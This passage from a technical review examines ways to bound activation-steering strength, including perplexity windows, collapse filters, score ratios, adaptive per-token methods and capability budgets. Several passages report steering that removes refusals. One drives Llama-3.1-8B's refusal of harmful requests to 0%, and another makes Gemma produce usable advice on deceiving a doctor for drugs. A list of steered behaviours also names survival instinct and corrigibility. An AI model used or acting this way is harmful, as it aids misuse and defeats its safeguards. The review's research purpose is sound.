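The lower bound of 0.01 has little effect. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity cannot fall below 1 divided by the unsteered perplexity. The bound can therefore reject something only if the unsteered perplexity is above 100. At the unsteered median of 27.5 on harmless prompts, even a perfectly predictable loop of repeated text would have a ratio of 0.036 and pass.

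Several accepted settings have ratios low enough to need an explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, two competing methods fell within the window at 0.34 and 0.37, as did Saadatinia and colleagues' own method at 0.12 in a test of its components. The steered text may have been looping, or the unsteered text may have been unusually bad, in which case a ratio well below 1 could be a real improvement. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, which produces more improbable tokens than the lower temperatures common in chatbots, and many of the prompts were fragments of abusive web pages. In one of their examples, the judge gave the unsteered Llama continuation 0.72 out of 2 for fluency and the steered one 1.85.

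The ten samples that the paper prints with individual ratios are readable, but their ratios run only from 0.52 to 1.08. The paper prints no evidence that text at 0.3 is readable, let alone at 0.12. It also describes fluency as staying near baseline in a set of Llama runs with ratios between 0.07 and 0.23. That is hard to accept, because perplexity had fallen by at least three quarters. A floor of about 0.5 would fit the samples better. An operator could send text below the floor to a human reader or check its type-token ratio instead of rejecting it.

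Settings close to the upper bound of 1.5 are also uncertain. When Saadatinia and colleagues rebuilt their toxicity vector for Gemma from two different draws of examples, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of the settings they accepted had ratios of 1.37 and 1.49, so a new draw could plausibly push them over the bound.

They did not apply the window to every result. In a separate experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests. A coefficient of −3 reduced the refusal rate from 89% to 0% and raised median perplexity from 13.4 to 35.7. They describe the resulting answers as coherent, but the perplexity ratio of 2.7 is far outside the window. At −1, where the ratio was 0.64, the refusal rate was still 78%.

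### A filter for collapsed text

A collapse filter tests each output separately, so a few ruined answers cannot disappear into an average. Khan and colleagues reject an output if any of the following is true:

- it has fewer than five tokens
- one token appears more than 15 times in a row
- its perplexity under the unsteered model is above e⁵, or about 148

Each test targets a failure that a person would recognise at once. The thresholds are loose enough that the filter should reject little healthy text, apart from very short answers, but they also let through a good deal of damaged text. If unsteered answers have a perplexity of 6, a steered answer can have more than 20 times that perplexity and still pass. Macocco and colleagues' "Carrots are carrot" loop passes all three tests however long it runs, because its perplexity is low and no single token repeats consecutively. Counting repeated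 phrases as well as repeated tokens would catch it.

How rejected outputs are counted matters as much as the thresholds. Khan and colleagues removed about 24% of their results at layer 20 and calculated refusal rates from the rest. This keeps gibberish out of the refusal rate, but it can make a destructive setting look effective. If the filter removes 60 of 100 answers and 20 of the remaining 40 are refusals, the filtered refusal rate is 50%, although the model gave a usable refusal to only 20% of the prompts. For a filter to limit steering strength, it needs a cap on the share of outputs it may reject.

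### One cap, two vectors

Two vectors from *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) show how much the result of such a cap depends on the vector. Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors from different selections of safety-training examples and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scaled each vector to length 1 and applied it at layer 16 to the last prompt token and every generated token. They subtracted it on harmful requests to make the model comply, and added it on harmless ones to make the model refuse. They tested every whole-number coefficient up to about 12 for subtraction and 8 for addition.

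These two vectors came from examples ranked by Min-K%++, a score that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. One vector used the 128 lowest-ranked examples each of refusal and compliance, and the other used the 128 highest-ranked of each. A coefficient "flips" a prompt if it changes the response as intended without making it degenerate.

| Vector built from | Prompts lost to degenerate text | Average share of prompts flipped at some coefficient |
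|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked examples | 4.1% | 91.5% |
| Highest-ranked examples | 40.9% | 48.9% |

Suppose the operator caps degenerate outputs at 10%. Bodin and colleagues count a prompt as lost if its output degenerates at one or more of the tested coefficients. With the first vector, 4.1% of prompts are lost, so no single coefficient can exceed the cap, and the operator can use the whole tested range. With the second vector, 40.9% are lost. If prompts that degenerate at one coefficient also degenerate at every stronger one, about 41% degenerate at the strongest, and the operator has to set the limit below it.

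Finding the stopping point requires a count at each coefficient, not just a total over the whole sweep. The counts below are invented, but they end at about the same totals.

| Coefficient | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector, degenerate outputs per 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second vector, degenerate outputs per 100 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 16 | 29 | 41 |

These counts allow every coefficient up to 12 for the first vector and up to 6 for the second. The result of 7 failures in 100 at a coefficient of 6 still needs confirming, because a setting that breaks more than 10% of prompts could produce that result by chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the operator would need no more than 4 failures in 100 new prompts.

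The real totals may also understate the damage. For every vector in this comparison, the share flipped and the share lost add up to between about 90% and 100%, as expected if prompts that flipped at a low coefficient and then broke at a higher one did not count as lost. In that case, the first vector could break more than 4.1% of prompts at its strongest setting. The share flipped may overstate what an operator can achieve, because it uses the best coefficient for each prompt, whereas an operator usually has to choose one coefficient for all prompts.

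Saadatinia and colleagues counted how many steering coefficients stayed within their perplexity window, both for their own vectors and for Contrastive Activation Addition. They tested both methods at the same four layers of Gemma-2-2B, using seven coefficients from −4 to 2. For toxicity, all seven were within the window for their method, but only two were for Contrastive Activation Addition. For sycophancy, the counts were four and one, and the one was a coefficient of 0. However, Contrastive Activation Addition reduced toxicity more within the window, by 0.232 against 0.113. The paper does not describe scaling the two kinds of vector to a common length, so Contrastive Activation Addition's range may be narrower partly because its vectors are longer. A wider range of raw coefficients therefore does not show that a vector is safer or better.

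### Effect divided by perplexity ratio

Von Rütte and colleagues proposed a score that weighs the effect against the damage:

score(α) = [ p(α) − p(0) ] / R(α)

Here p is the probability that a response shows the target concept and R is the perplexity ratio. The perplexity measurements use 128 high-quality conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection, so this is reference perplexity. The argument for this score is that it ranks a setting higher if it gets more effect for the same damage, whereas a fixed limit treats every setting within it as equally good.

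To summarise a sweep in one number, they fitted curves to it. They assumed that the effect follows a hyperbolic tangent, which climbs at first and levels off once the concept is nearly always present, and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with the square of the coefficient α. With constants chosen for illustration, the effect might be tanh(0.5α) and the perplexity ratio exp(0.02α²).

| Coefficient | Effect | Perplexity ratio | Score |
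|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 0.14 |

The score rises and then falls as the steering coefficient increases. Beyond a coefficient of about 3, steering harder adds almost no effect, while perplexity keeps climbing. Coefficients of 1 and 6 score nearly the same, but a coefficient of 1 leaves the text almost unchanged, while 6 doubles its perplexity. An operator who tests only strong settings could conclude that a good vector does not work.

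In these fitted curves, the effect levels off and only the score falls. But a measured behaviour can also fall, as the share of true and informative answers did in Li and colleagues' experiments. An operator should therefore plot the effect as well as any combined score.

The main weakness of the ratio is that a large effect can offset a lot of damage. An effect of 0.3 at a perplexity ratio of 1.1 scores 0.27, while an effect of 0.9 at a perplexity ratio of 3 scores 0.30. The score also doesn't measure whether the effect is the intended one. Von Rütte and colleagues' highest score, 1.00, went to a vector they had trained on examples of appropriate behaviour, meaning help with harmless requests and refusal of toxic ones. The vector instead raised or lowered Mistral's compliance regardless of what the user asked for.

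Bo and colleagues later used the same score to find working ranges for their sliders. They tested five open models at steering strengths from −30 to 30 on 30 real user questions, such as where to eat in San Francisco, and looked for the range where the score stayed acceptable. They set the range at ±30 for three models and ±10 for the other two. For the user study, they mapped a slider from −100 to 100 onto the range for Gemma-2-9B, so that participants could not push the model into gibberish. This is a sensible use of a fluency limit in a low-stakes product. But they call the ranges approximate and give no numerical cut-off, so another operator could not reproduce the decision exactly. They also set one range per model for all five preferences, even though each preference had its own vector.

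### The harmonic mean of concept and fluency

The remaining rule uses judged scores instead of perplexity. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, has an LLM judge rate each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. If c is the concept score and f the fluency score, their harmonic mean is

H = 2cf / (c + f)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. For example, if a coefficient of 9 gives a concept score of 1.9 and a fluency score of 0.3, the ordinary average is 1.1 but the harmonic mean is 0.52. If a coefficient of 5 gives scores of 1.4 and 1.7, the harmonic mean is 1.54. A vector that does nothing also gets a low harmonic mean, whereas a coefficient of 0 always passes a perplexity window because its ratio is exactly 1.

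In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this rule to compare steering methods under attack. They tested 12 strengths for each method, chose the one with the highest harmonic mean of concept and fluency scores, and then tried to undo the steering with adversarial prompts. The rule suits that purpose because it lets them compare each method at its best setting.

The rule suits an operator less well, because some coefficient always has the highest score, even if all the scores are poor. On a version of Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, Castillo and colleagues found that ordinary difference-in-means vectors made the concept appear strongly only at coefficients where response quality had collapsed. A minimum fluency score would reject such settings. The rule also returns a single coefficient, but an operator could get an operating range by accepting every coefficient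 whose score is within, say, 10% of the best.

Without the instruction score, a response can also score highly while ignoring the user's request. A fluent, enthusiastic paragraph about hotels in general earns 2 for concept and 2 for fluency, even if the user asked for directions to the station. Including an instruction score of 0.5 lowers the harmonic mean from 2 to 1.

The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half the responses show the concept in broken text, scoring 2 for concept and 0 for fluency, and the other half are fluent but lack the concept, scoring 0 and 2. Both scores average 1, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 1, even though no response is usable. Calculating the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging gives 0.

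### The case for a fluency limit

Setting a fluency limit takes little compute. With reference perplexity, testing nine coefficients on 100 texts takes 900 passes through the model. The test also needs no labels, and it stays the same whether the vector is for humour, French or refusal. Limits based on benchmark accuracy require questions with known answers, and measuring the effect requires a classifier or a rubric for each new behaviour.

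Most importantly, it detects collapse that the effect score misses. When Saadatinia and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to one, two, three and four layers of Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell by 0.101 each time, so the four settings were equally good by that measure alone.

| Layers steered | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
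| 3 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

An upper bound of 1.5 rejects the last three settings before the operator has spent anything on slower tests of what the model says.

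## Limits computed from the activations during generation

A sweep produces a single coefficient that is used for every prompt and token. Several methods instead calculate the coefficient from the activations while the model generates text, so it can be large at one token and zero at the next. They limit another quantity, such as an angle or a distance, and derive the coefficient from it.

### Why stronger steering damages text

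At the end of its computation, a model has one number for each possible next token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives the probabilities. Suppose each unit of the coefficient α raises the logit of token z by M(z). If p₀ is the unsteered probability, the steered one is

p_α(z) = p₀(z) × exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) × exp(αM(z′))

with the sum running over all tokens z′. Take a model that can continue "The rooms are" with only three words, and an enthusiasm vector that raises the logit of "small" by 0, "pleasant" by 1 and "lovely" by 2 per unit. The last column shows how much worse the steered model predicts text that follows the unsteered probabilities.

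| Coefficient | "small" | "pleasant" | "lovely" | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| 6 | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 484 |

A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. That average rises as steering gets stronger. "Pleasant" therefore gains probability at first, peaks at a coefficient of about 2.2, and then loses probability to "lovely". The combined probability of the two enthusiastic words keeps rising, so a measure of enthusiasm would keep improving even as the probability concentrated on a single word.

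Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified model. Their proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept.
- The probability of a next token depends on the context only through its concept, and is higher when the two concepts match.
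- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.
- One linear map turns the steered activation into logits, with no further layers in between.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, so M(z) is the average log probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones, up to a constant that cancels in the softmax.

All tokens except those with the largest or smallest M follow the same rise and fall as "pleasant", and tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than those inside it. The probability of the target concept as a whole increases along an S-shaped curve, which agrees with the hyperbolic tangent that von Rütte and colleagues fitted to their measurements.

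For small coefficients, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small push in either direction makes it worse. This applies to the average over all text, and a weddings vector can still improve the prediction of wedding sentences. In the three-word example V is 0.186. At a coefficient of 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.09 and the exact figure is 0.12, but at 4 it gives 1.5 and the exact figure is 2.9. Von Rütte and colleagues' assumption that log perplexity grows with the square of the coefficient therefore has theoretical support only near zero.

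Real models also normalise the activation, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer uses it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, because of this, the logits approach those of the steering vector alone as steering at every position gets stronger. The prompt's effect fades and cross-entropy levels off, whereas in the three-word example it would grow without limit.

They checked these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero and flat at large coefficients in every model. At a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The S-shaped curve for the concept was less reliable. At some layers and strengths, the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the text degenerated without showing the concept. When they steered the final layer,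 the most probable tokens were those with the most extreme M, but this generally did not hold at intermediate layers. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than which tokens become most probable.

One reason to vary the coefficient is that each token's peak depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too high for another.

### Direction and length

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects by describing an activation by its length, r, and the cosine of its angle to the steering vector, c. The cosine is 1 when the activation points in the same direction as the steering vector and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

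They first tested whether a concept is stored in an activation's direction or its length. On seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the full activation, its direction alone, or its length alone. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 81.6% with the full activation, 81.1% with direction alone and 53.8% with length alone. Results were similar for the other models and concepts, with length alone close to chance.

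If direction carries the concept, an operator can set a target cosine γ and calculate the coefficient that each token needs. For a steering vector of length 1, it is

α = r × ( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

If the steering vector is (1, 0), an activation of (0, 4) needs a coefficient of 3 to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the vector, and becomes (3, 4). An activation already at (3, 4) needs a coefficient of 0, whereas plain addition would push it further along the vector.

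The new activation has length 5 instead of 4. Spherical steering instead rotates the activation, which keeps the length at 4 and gives (2.4, 3.2). This has the same direction as the new activation, but the second number, which represents everything unrelated to the concept, has shrunk by a fifth, from 4 to 3.2. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to several target cosines, then either kept the original length or increased it by 20%. Perplexity here is reference perplexity on Wikipedia passages, and the gain is the average improvement on the target task in percentage points.

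| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Length matters mainly at strengths that any sensible fluency limit would exclude. In the last row, extra length almost halves perplexity and changes the gain by little more than a point, but the perplexity ratio is still 83.5, which means that steering badly damages the model's fluency. At 0.3, where most of the gain is already available, length makes almost no difference.

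Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated activation of fixed length has too little room left for the other information that fluent text requires. Two things count against this hypothesis. First, models normalise activations before each layer, so the next layer receives nearly the same input from (3, 4) as from (2.4, 3.2), which has the same direction but is shorter. The difference in length mostly affects how much later layers can alter the running total. Second, when they added the steering vector with a fixed coefficient at every token, restoring the original length afterwards barely changed perplexity. A fixed target angle may reduce fluency partly because it turns the activation of the prompt's first token as far as any other. In Llama and Qwen models that activation is far longer than the rest, so a fixed coefficient hardly turns it.

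### Strength from the expected change in the next token

An early method for setting the strength at each token is Dynamic Activation Composition, from Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. At each token, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the next-token probabilities without steering, and again with a coefficient of 2.
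2. It keeps only the most probable tokens from each distribution, up to a set total probability such as 0.5, and pools them.
3. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over the pooled tokens.
4. It uses that divergence as the coefficient, up to a maximum of 2.

In symbols, with p̃₀ and p̃₂ for the two shortened distributions,

α = min( KL(p̃₀ ‖ p̃₂), 2 )

In the three-word example, the divergence at a coefficient of 2 is 0.59 before any shortening, so the model would write the next word with a coefficient of about 0.59. Once the text shows the behaviour, strong steering would change little, so the coefficient falls towards zero.

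The rule bounds only the coefficient, and the researchers chose its maximum of 2 by hand. The rest of the rule does the opposite of what a safety limit should do, because it applies the most steering to the tokens that steering would disturb most.

Scalena and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, steering it simultaneously towards one of four languages and towards unsafe or informal answers. In most cases the method gave the best balance between the intended behaviour and low perplexity, and it raised perplexity only slightly. The steering coefficient usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

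However, their fluency measure can give readable text a worse score than nonsense. It is the rise in perplexity over a baseline in which worked examples in the prompt produce the behaviour. In one example of steering towards Italian, a constant coefficient of 4 produced Italian-looking nonsense and a rise of 5.09, while steering only the first token produced a readable English sentence and a rise of 26.75. The English sentence scored much worse because it was in the wrong language, so a limit based on this measure would have rejected it before the nonsense.

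### Bounds on where the activation may land

In-Distribution Steering, from Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, bounds the distance between a steered activation and the activations that normally accompany the target behaviour. The researchers collect activations at the last token of prompts where the unsteered model already shows the behaviour. They reduce these to the few directions that explain 40% of the variation, and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance of a reduced activation x from this group is the Mahalanobis distance:

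d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The method measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between directions. The threshold ε is the distance that 95% of the group falls within. At every token, the method solves a quadratic equation to find the largest α that keeps the steered activation within ε, and steers with that α. It steers only the layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt reasonably well.

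Suppose the reduced activations have two numbers. In the target group, the first averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Let ε be 2.5, and let the steering vector add 1 to the first number. An activation of (0, 3) must satisfy

(α − 5)² + (3/2)² ≤ 2.5²

so the largest permitted coefficient is 7. An activation of (0, 6) cannot satisfy the bound at any coefficient, because its second number alone puts it three standard deviations away. The method then uses a coefficient of 5, which brings the activation as close as possible but leaves it outside.

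The example also shows that "in-distribution" overstates how typical the steered activations are. The first activation lands at 7, well beyond the group's average of 5, because the method always goes to the far edge of the permitted region. Only 5% of normal activations lie beyond that edge, but most steered ones sit exactly on it. The reduction also discards 60% of the variation, and the bound does not cover steering's effects there.

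Clamping is simpler. It bounds the projection, which is how far the activation extends along the steering vector. As a baseline, Vogels and colleagues used a version of MERA, an adaptive method from 2025, with the coefficient

α = max( 0, (λ − vᵀh) / ‖v‖² )

Here h is the activation, vᵀh is its dot product with the steering vector v, and λ is a threshold. Steering raises the dot product to λ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so λ is a floor. For example, with v = (2, 0) and λ = 6, the activation (0, 4) gets a coefficient of 1.5 and moves to (3, 4), while (5, 4) does not move. A ceiling instead lowers the dot product to λ if it is higher. The floor ensures a minimum amount of the behaviour but does not limit how far an activation moves to reach it.

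Vogels and colleagues compared both methods with fixed coefficients on three open-ended tasks. The positive success score is the share of answers lacking the target behaviour which steering corrected, and the negative success score is the share of good answers which it spoiled. Both scores are averages over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Refusal task, success | Refusal task, perplexity | Other two tasks, success | Other two tasks, perplexity |
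|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| Floor on the projection | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 0.07 | 3.9 |

The distance bound worked on all three tasks with the same threshold, while neither fixed coefficient worked on all three. This is good evidence that the bound can save an operator some tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-chosen fixed coefficient. On the refusal task, a coefficient of 1 achieved nearly the same success at lower perplexity. On the other tasks, both coefficients look too weak, so a fuller sweep of coefficients might have closed the gap.

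The floor's failure on the refusal task may have more to do with its threshold than with clamping. The researchers calibrated λ on classifying text messages as spam, which requires only one token of output. With Gemma-2-2B, the floor's average coefficient was 0.28 on both the refusal task and a task about preferring immediate rewards, but perplexity was 18.1 on the refusal task and 3.9 on the rewards task.

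In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered along sparse-autoencoder directions and clamped the steered feature activations to between 0 and 40. They also preserved the activation's length and applied a repetition penalty. Together, the three measures sharply reduced perplexity and repetition, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of clamping.

In their main experiment, Eshraghi and colleagues limited how often they steered by adding the vector at each token with probability p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering about half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. The toxicity comparison used the same coefficient for every p, so it doesn't show whether a weaker coefficient at every token would work just as well.

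### Strength from a classifier

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering uses a classifier to decide how much steering each token needs. To reduce toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a small classifier at each layer to tell the activations of 32 toxic sentences from those of 32 harmless ones. For each activation t, the classifier gives a probability h(t) that the content is toxic. If T(t) is the activation after full steering, the model receives

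t′ = (1 − h(t)) × t + h(t) × T(t)

Full steering adds λv to t, while this method adds h(t)λv, so the coefficient of v lies between 0 and λ. This bounds the share of full steering that a token receives. The method does not check how far the result is from normal activations, and the operator still has to choose λ.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the setting with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table compares ordinary vector addition with the scaled version.

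| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, ordinary | Toxicity, scaled | Perplexity ratio, ordinary | Perplexity ratio, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Scaling removed more toxicity in all three models without raising perplexity further. But the perplexity limit is tested on Wikipedia sentences, which are rarely toxic, so the classifier mostly turns steering down on them. The limit is therefore a poor measure of fluency on prompts that trigger strong steering. In a demonstration with bananas standing in for toxic content, the scaled method wrote a normal continuation of a neutral story about an old man, but when given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, it wrote that the monkey "lives in the file". An operator who uses such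 a method needs to measure output perplexity separately on prompts that trigger steering.

### What staying near normal activations guarantees

Keeping activations close to their usual values gives later layers input similar to what they handled in training. This makes collapse less likely but does not ensure that the output is true, because models also produce falsehoods from normal activations. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, LLaMA-7B failed most of the TruthfulQA questions even without steering.

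A distance bound also compares an activation with those from many other prompts, so it can miss an activation that is normal for one prompt but wrong for another. For example, a model has normal activations when it truthfully describes a seaside hotel. If steering moves the activations for an inland hotel into the same region, they will pass the bound, and the model may describe a view of the sea.

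The risk occurs in practice. Vogels and colleagues used In-Distribution Steering to push six models towards correct answers on MMLU. In four models it corrected between 16% and 18% of the wrong answers, but it reduced Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 28% and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 49%. Some of the steered activations may have been outside the threshold, since the method cannot always keep them within it.

Harmful requests raise the same problem, because the bound keeps activations close to whatever target behaviour the operator chooses. In one example, Vogels and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B to answer a request for help deceiving a doctor to obtain prescription drugs. Setting a floor on the projection produced gibberish, while In-Distribution Steering produced clear, usable advice.

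## Checking the range against lost abilities

A steered model can get worse at arithmetic or lose access to facts while still writing good English. An operator can check for such losses by giving the model the same benchmark questions with and without steering. A capability budget is the largest drop in benchmark accuracy that the operator will accept from a steering setting.

Steering can lower a model's accuracy while raising its perplexity only slightly. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that makes a model's reasoning depend less on the content of an argument. The method lowered accuracy on MMLU, more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in algebra and logic. It raised perplexity on multilingual web text by at most 5%, and the paper concludes from this small increase that the method operates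 safely and leaves the models' generative abilities unaltered.

### How a capability budget works

Raj used capability budgets to find operating ranges for Contrastive Activation Addition. He tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. He steered each model towards and away from each behaviour, which gives 56 combinations. For each one, he did the following:

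1. He chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, without looking at any benchmark.
2. At that layer, he tested coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a description).
3. He discarded every coefficient that broke the budget on any of the three, and kept the one with the largest effect among the rest. A coefficient of 0 was always available.
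4. He froze that setting and tested it on new questions. A setting that failed got no second choice.

The budget applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, not to the measured change itself. If L_k(α) is that lower end for benchmark k at coefficient α, and ε is the budget, the rule is

C(α) = min over k of L_k(α), accept if C(α) ≥ −ε

Suppose a coefficient lowers MMLU by 0.8 percentage points, ARC-Challenge by 0.5 and HellaSwag by 1.2, and the lower ends of their intervals are −2.1, −1.9 and −2.7. Then C is −2.7, so the setting passes a 3-point budget and fails a 1-point budget, although the largest measured drop is 1.2 points. The operator has to show that a large loss is unlikely, which is a stricter standard than failing to find one.

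### How many settings passed on new questions

"Joint survival" is the share of nonzero frozen settings that still changed the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions and still met the budget on all three benchmarks.

| Budget | Nonzero settings chosen | Survived | Joint survival | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
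| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The last column is more useful to an operator at the strictest budget. In 32 of the 56 combinations, no nonzero coefficient was both useful and within 1 point, and steering remained usable in only nine.

Accuracy was the main obstacle. With a 1-point accuracy budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour when retested, but only nine stayed within the budget. The behavioural effect was stable, raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. With a 3-point budget, 11 of the 55 settings failed on accuracy after passing on other questions from the same benchmarks, so an operator who skipped the second test would have accepted them.

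Some of these failures may be noise. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point either way, so the setting narrowly fails a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect such uncertainty. A 3-point budget leaves more room for this uncertainty, which probably explains much of the rise in survival from 37.5% to 72.7%.

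The benchmark that limited the coefficient was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so a budget based on MMLU alone would have allowed stronger steering in many cases.

### Perplexity and arithmetic under the 3-point budget

Raj then checked the 3-point settings with two tests he had not used to choose them. He measured reference perplexity on 128 passages from WikiText-2 and gave the models 64 school math word problems from GSM8K. Perplexity rose by an average of 6.63%, a ratio of about 1.07. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, or six to seven problems.

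The evidence for any single condition is weak. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval that excluded zero loss. If steering changed whether the answer was right on a fifth of the problems, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, so the test would often miss a real loss of 10 points. The results for the other 42 conditions are therefore inconclusive. All 56 conditions also used the same 64 problems, so if steering happened to hurt performance on a few of them, averaging across conditions would not remove that error.

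This loss may not have shown up on the protected benchmarks because they don't require the model to write anything. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the model picks an answer, and on HellaSwag it assigns probabilities to given endings. On GSM8K, however, it has to write out a solution under steering, and an early mistake carries through to the final answer.

Such mistakes also have little effect on perplexity, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a 100-token solution contains eight numbers that all have to be right, and steering lowers the probability of getting each one right from 0.97 to 0.95. The chance of a correct solution falls from 0.97⁸, or 78%, to 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the other 92 tokens are unaffected, the perplexity of the correct solution rises by less than 0.2%.

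### Whether a perplexity limit would have caught the loss

The averages alone don't answer this question. If the settings that raised perplexity most were also the ones that damaged arithmetic, a limit could have removed them. Raj's appendix correlates each kind of damage with the relative strength of the steering, but not with the other kind. Those two correlations still restrict the missing one. If a is the correlation of arithmetic loss with strength, and b is that of the rise in log perplexity with strength, the correlation between the two kinds of damage must lie within

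ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

| Model | Arithmetic loss and strength (a) | Log perplexity and strength (b) | Possible correlation between the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.355 | 0.711 | −0.40 to 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.820 | 0.942 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.662 | 0.886 | 0.24 to 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.353 | 0.727 | −0.39 to 0.90 |

In Llama 3.1, perplexity and arithmetic loss must have risen together fairly closely, and in Mistral at least to some extent. For Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the published figures are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Each row covers only 14 settings, and a few extreme settings can dominate this kind of correlation. That may have happened with Llama 3.1, where the correlation between arithmetic loss and strength drops from 0.82 to 0.49 when calculated on ranks.

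Even if perplexity correlates strongly with lost abilities, a limit on it has to be low enough to catch them. Saadatinia and colleagues' upper bound of 1.5, which allows a 50% rise, is too high. Perplexity rose by an average of 6.63% across 56 settings, which adds up to about 371 percentage points. If steering never lowered perplexity, it can have risen by more than 50% in at most seven settings, so at least seven of the 14 clear arithmetic losses would have passed.

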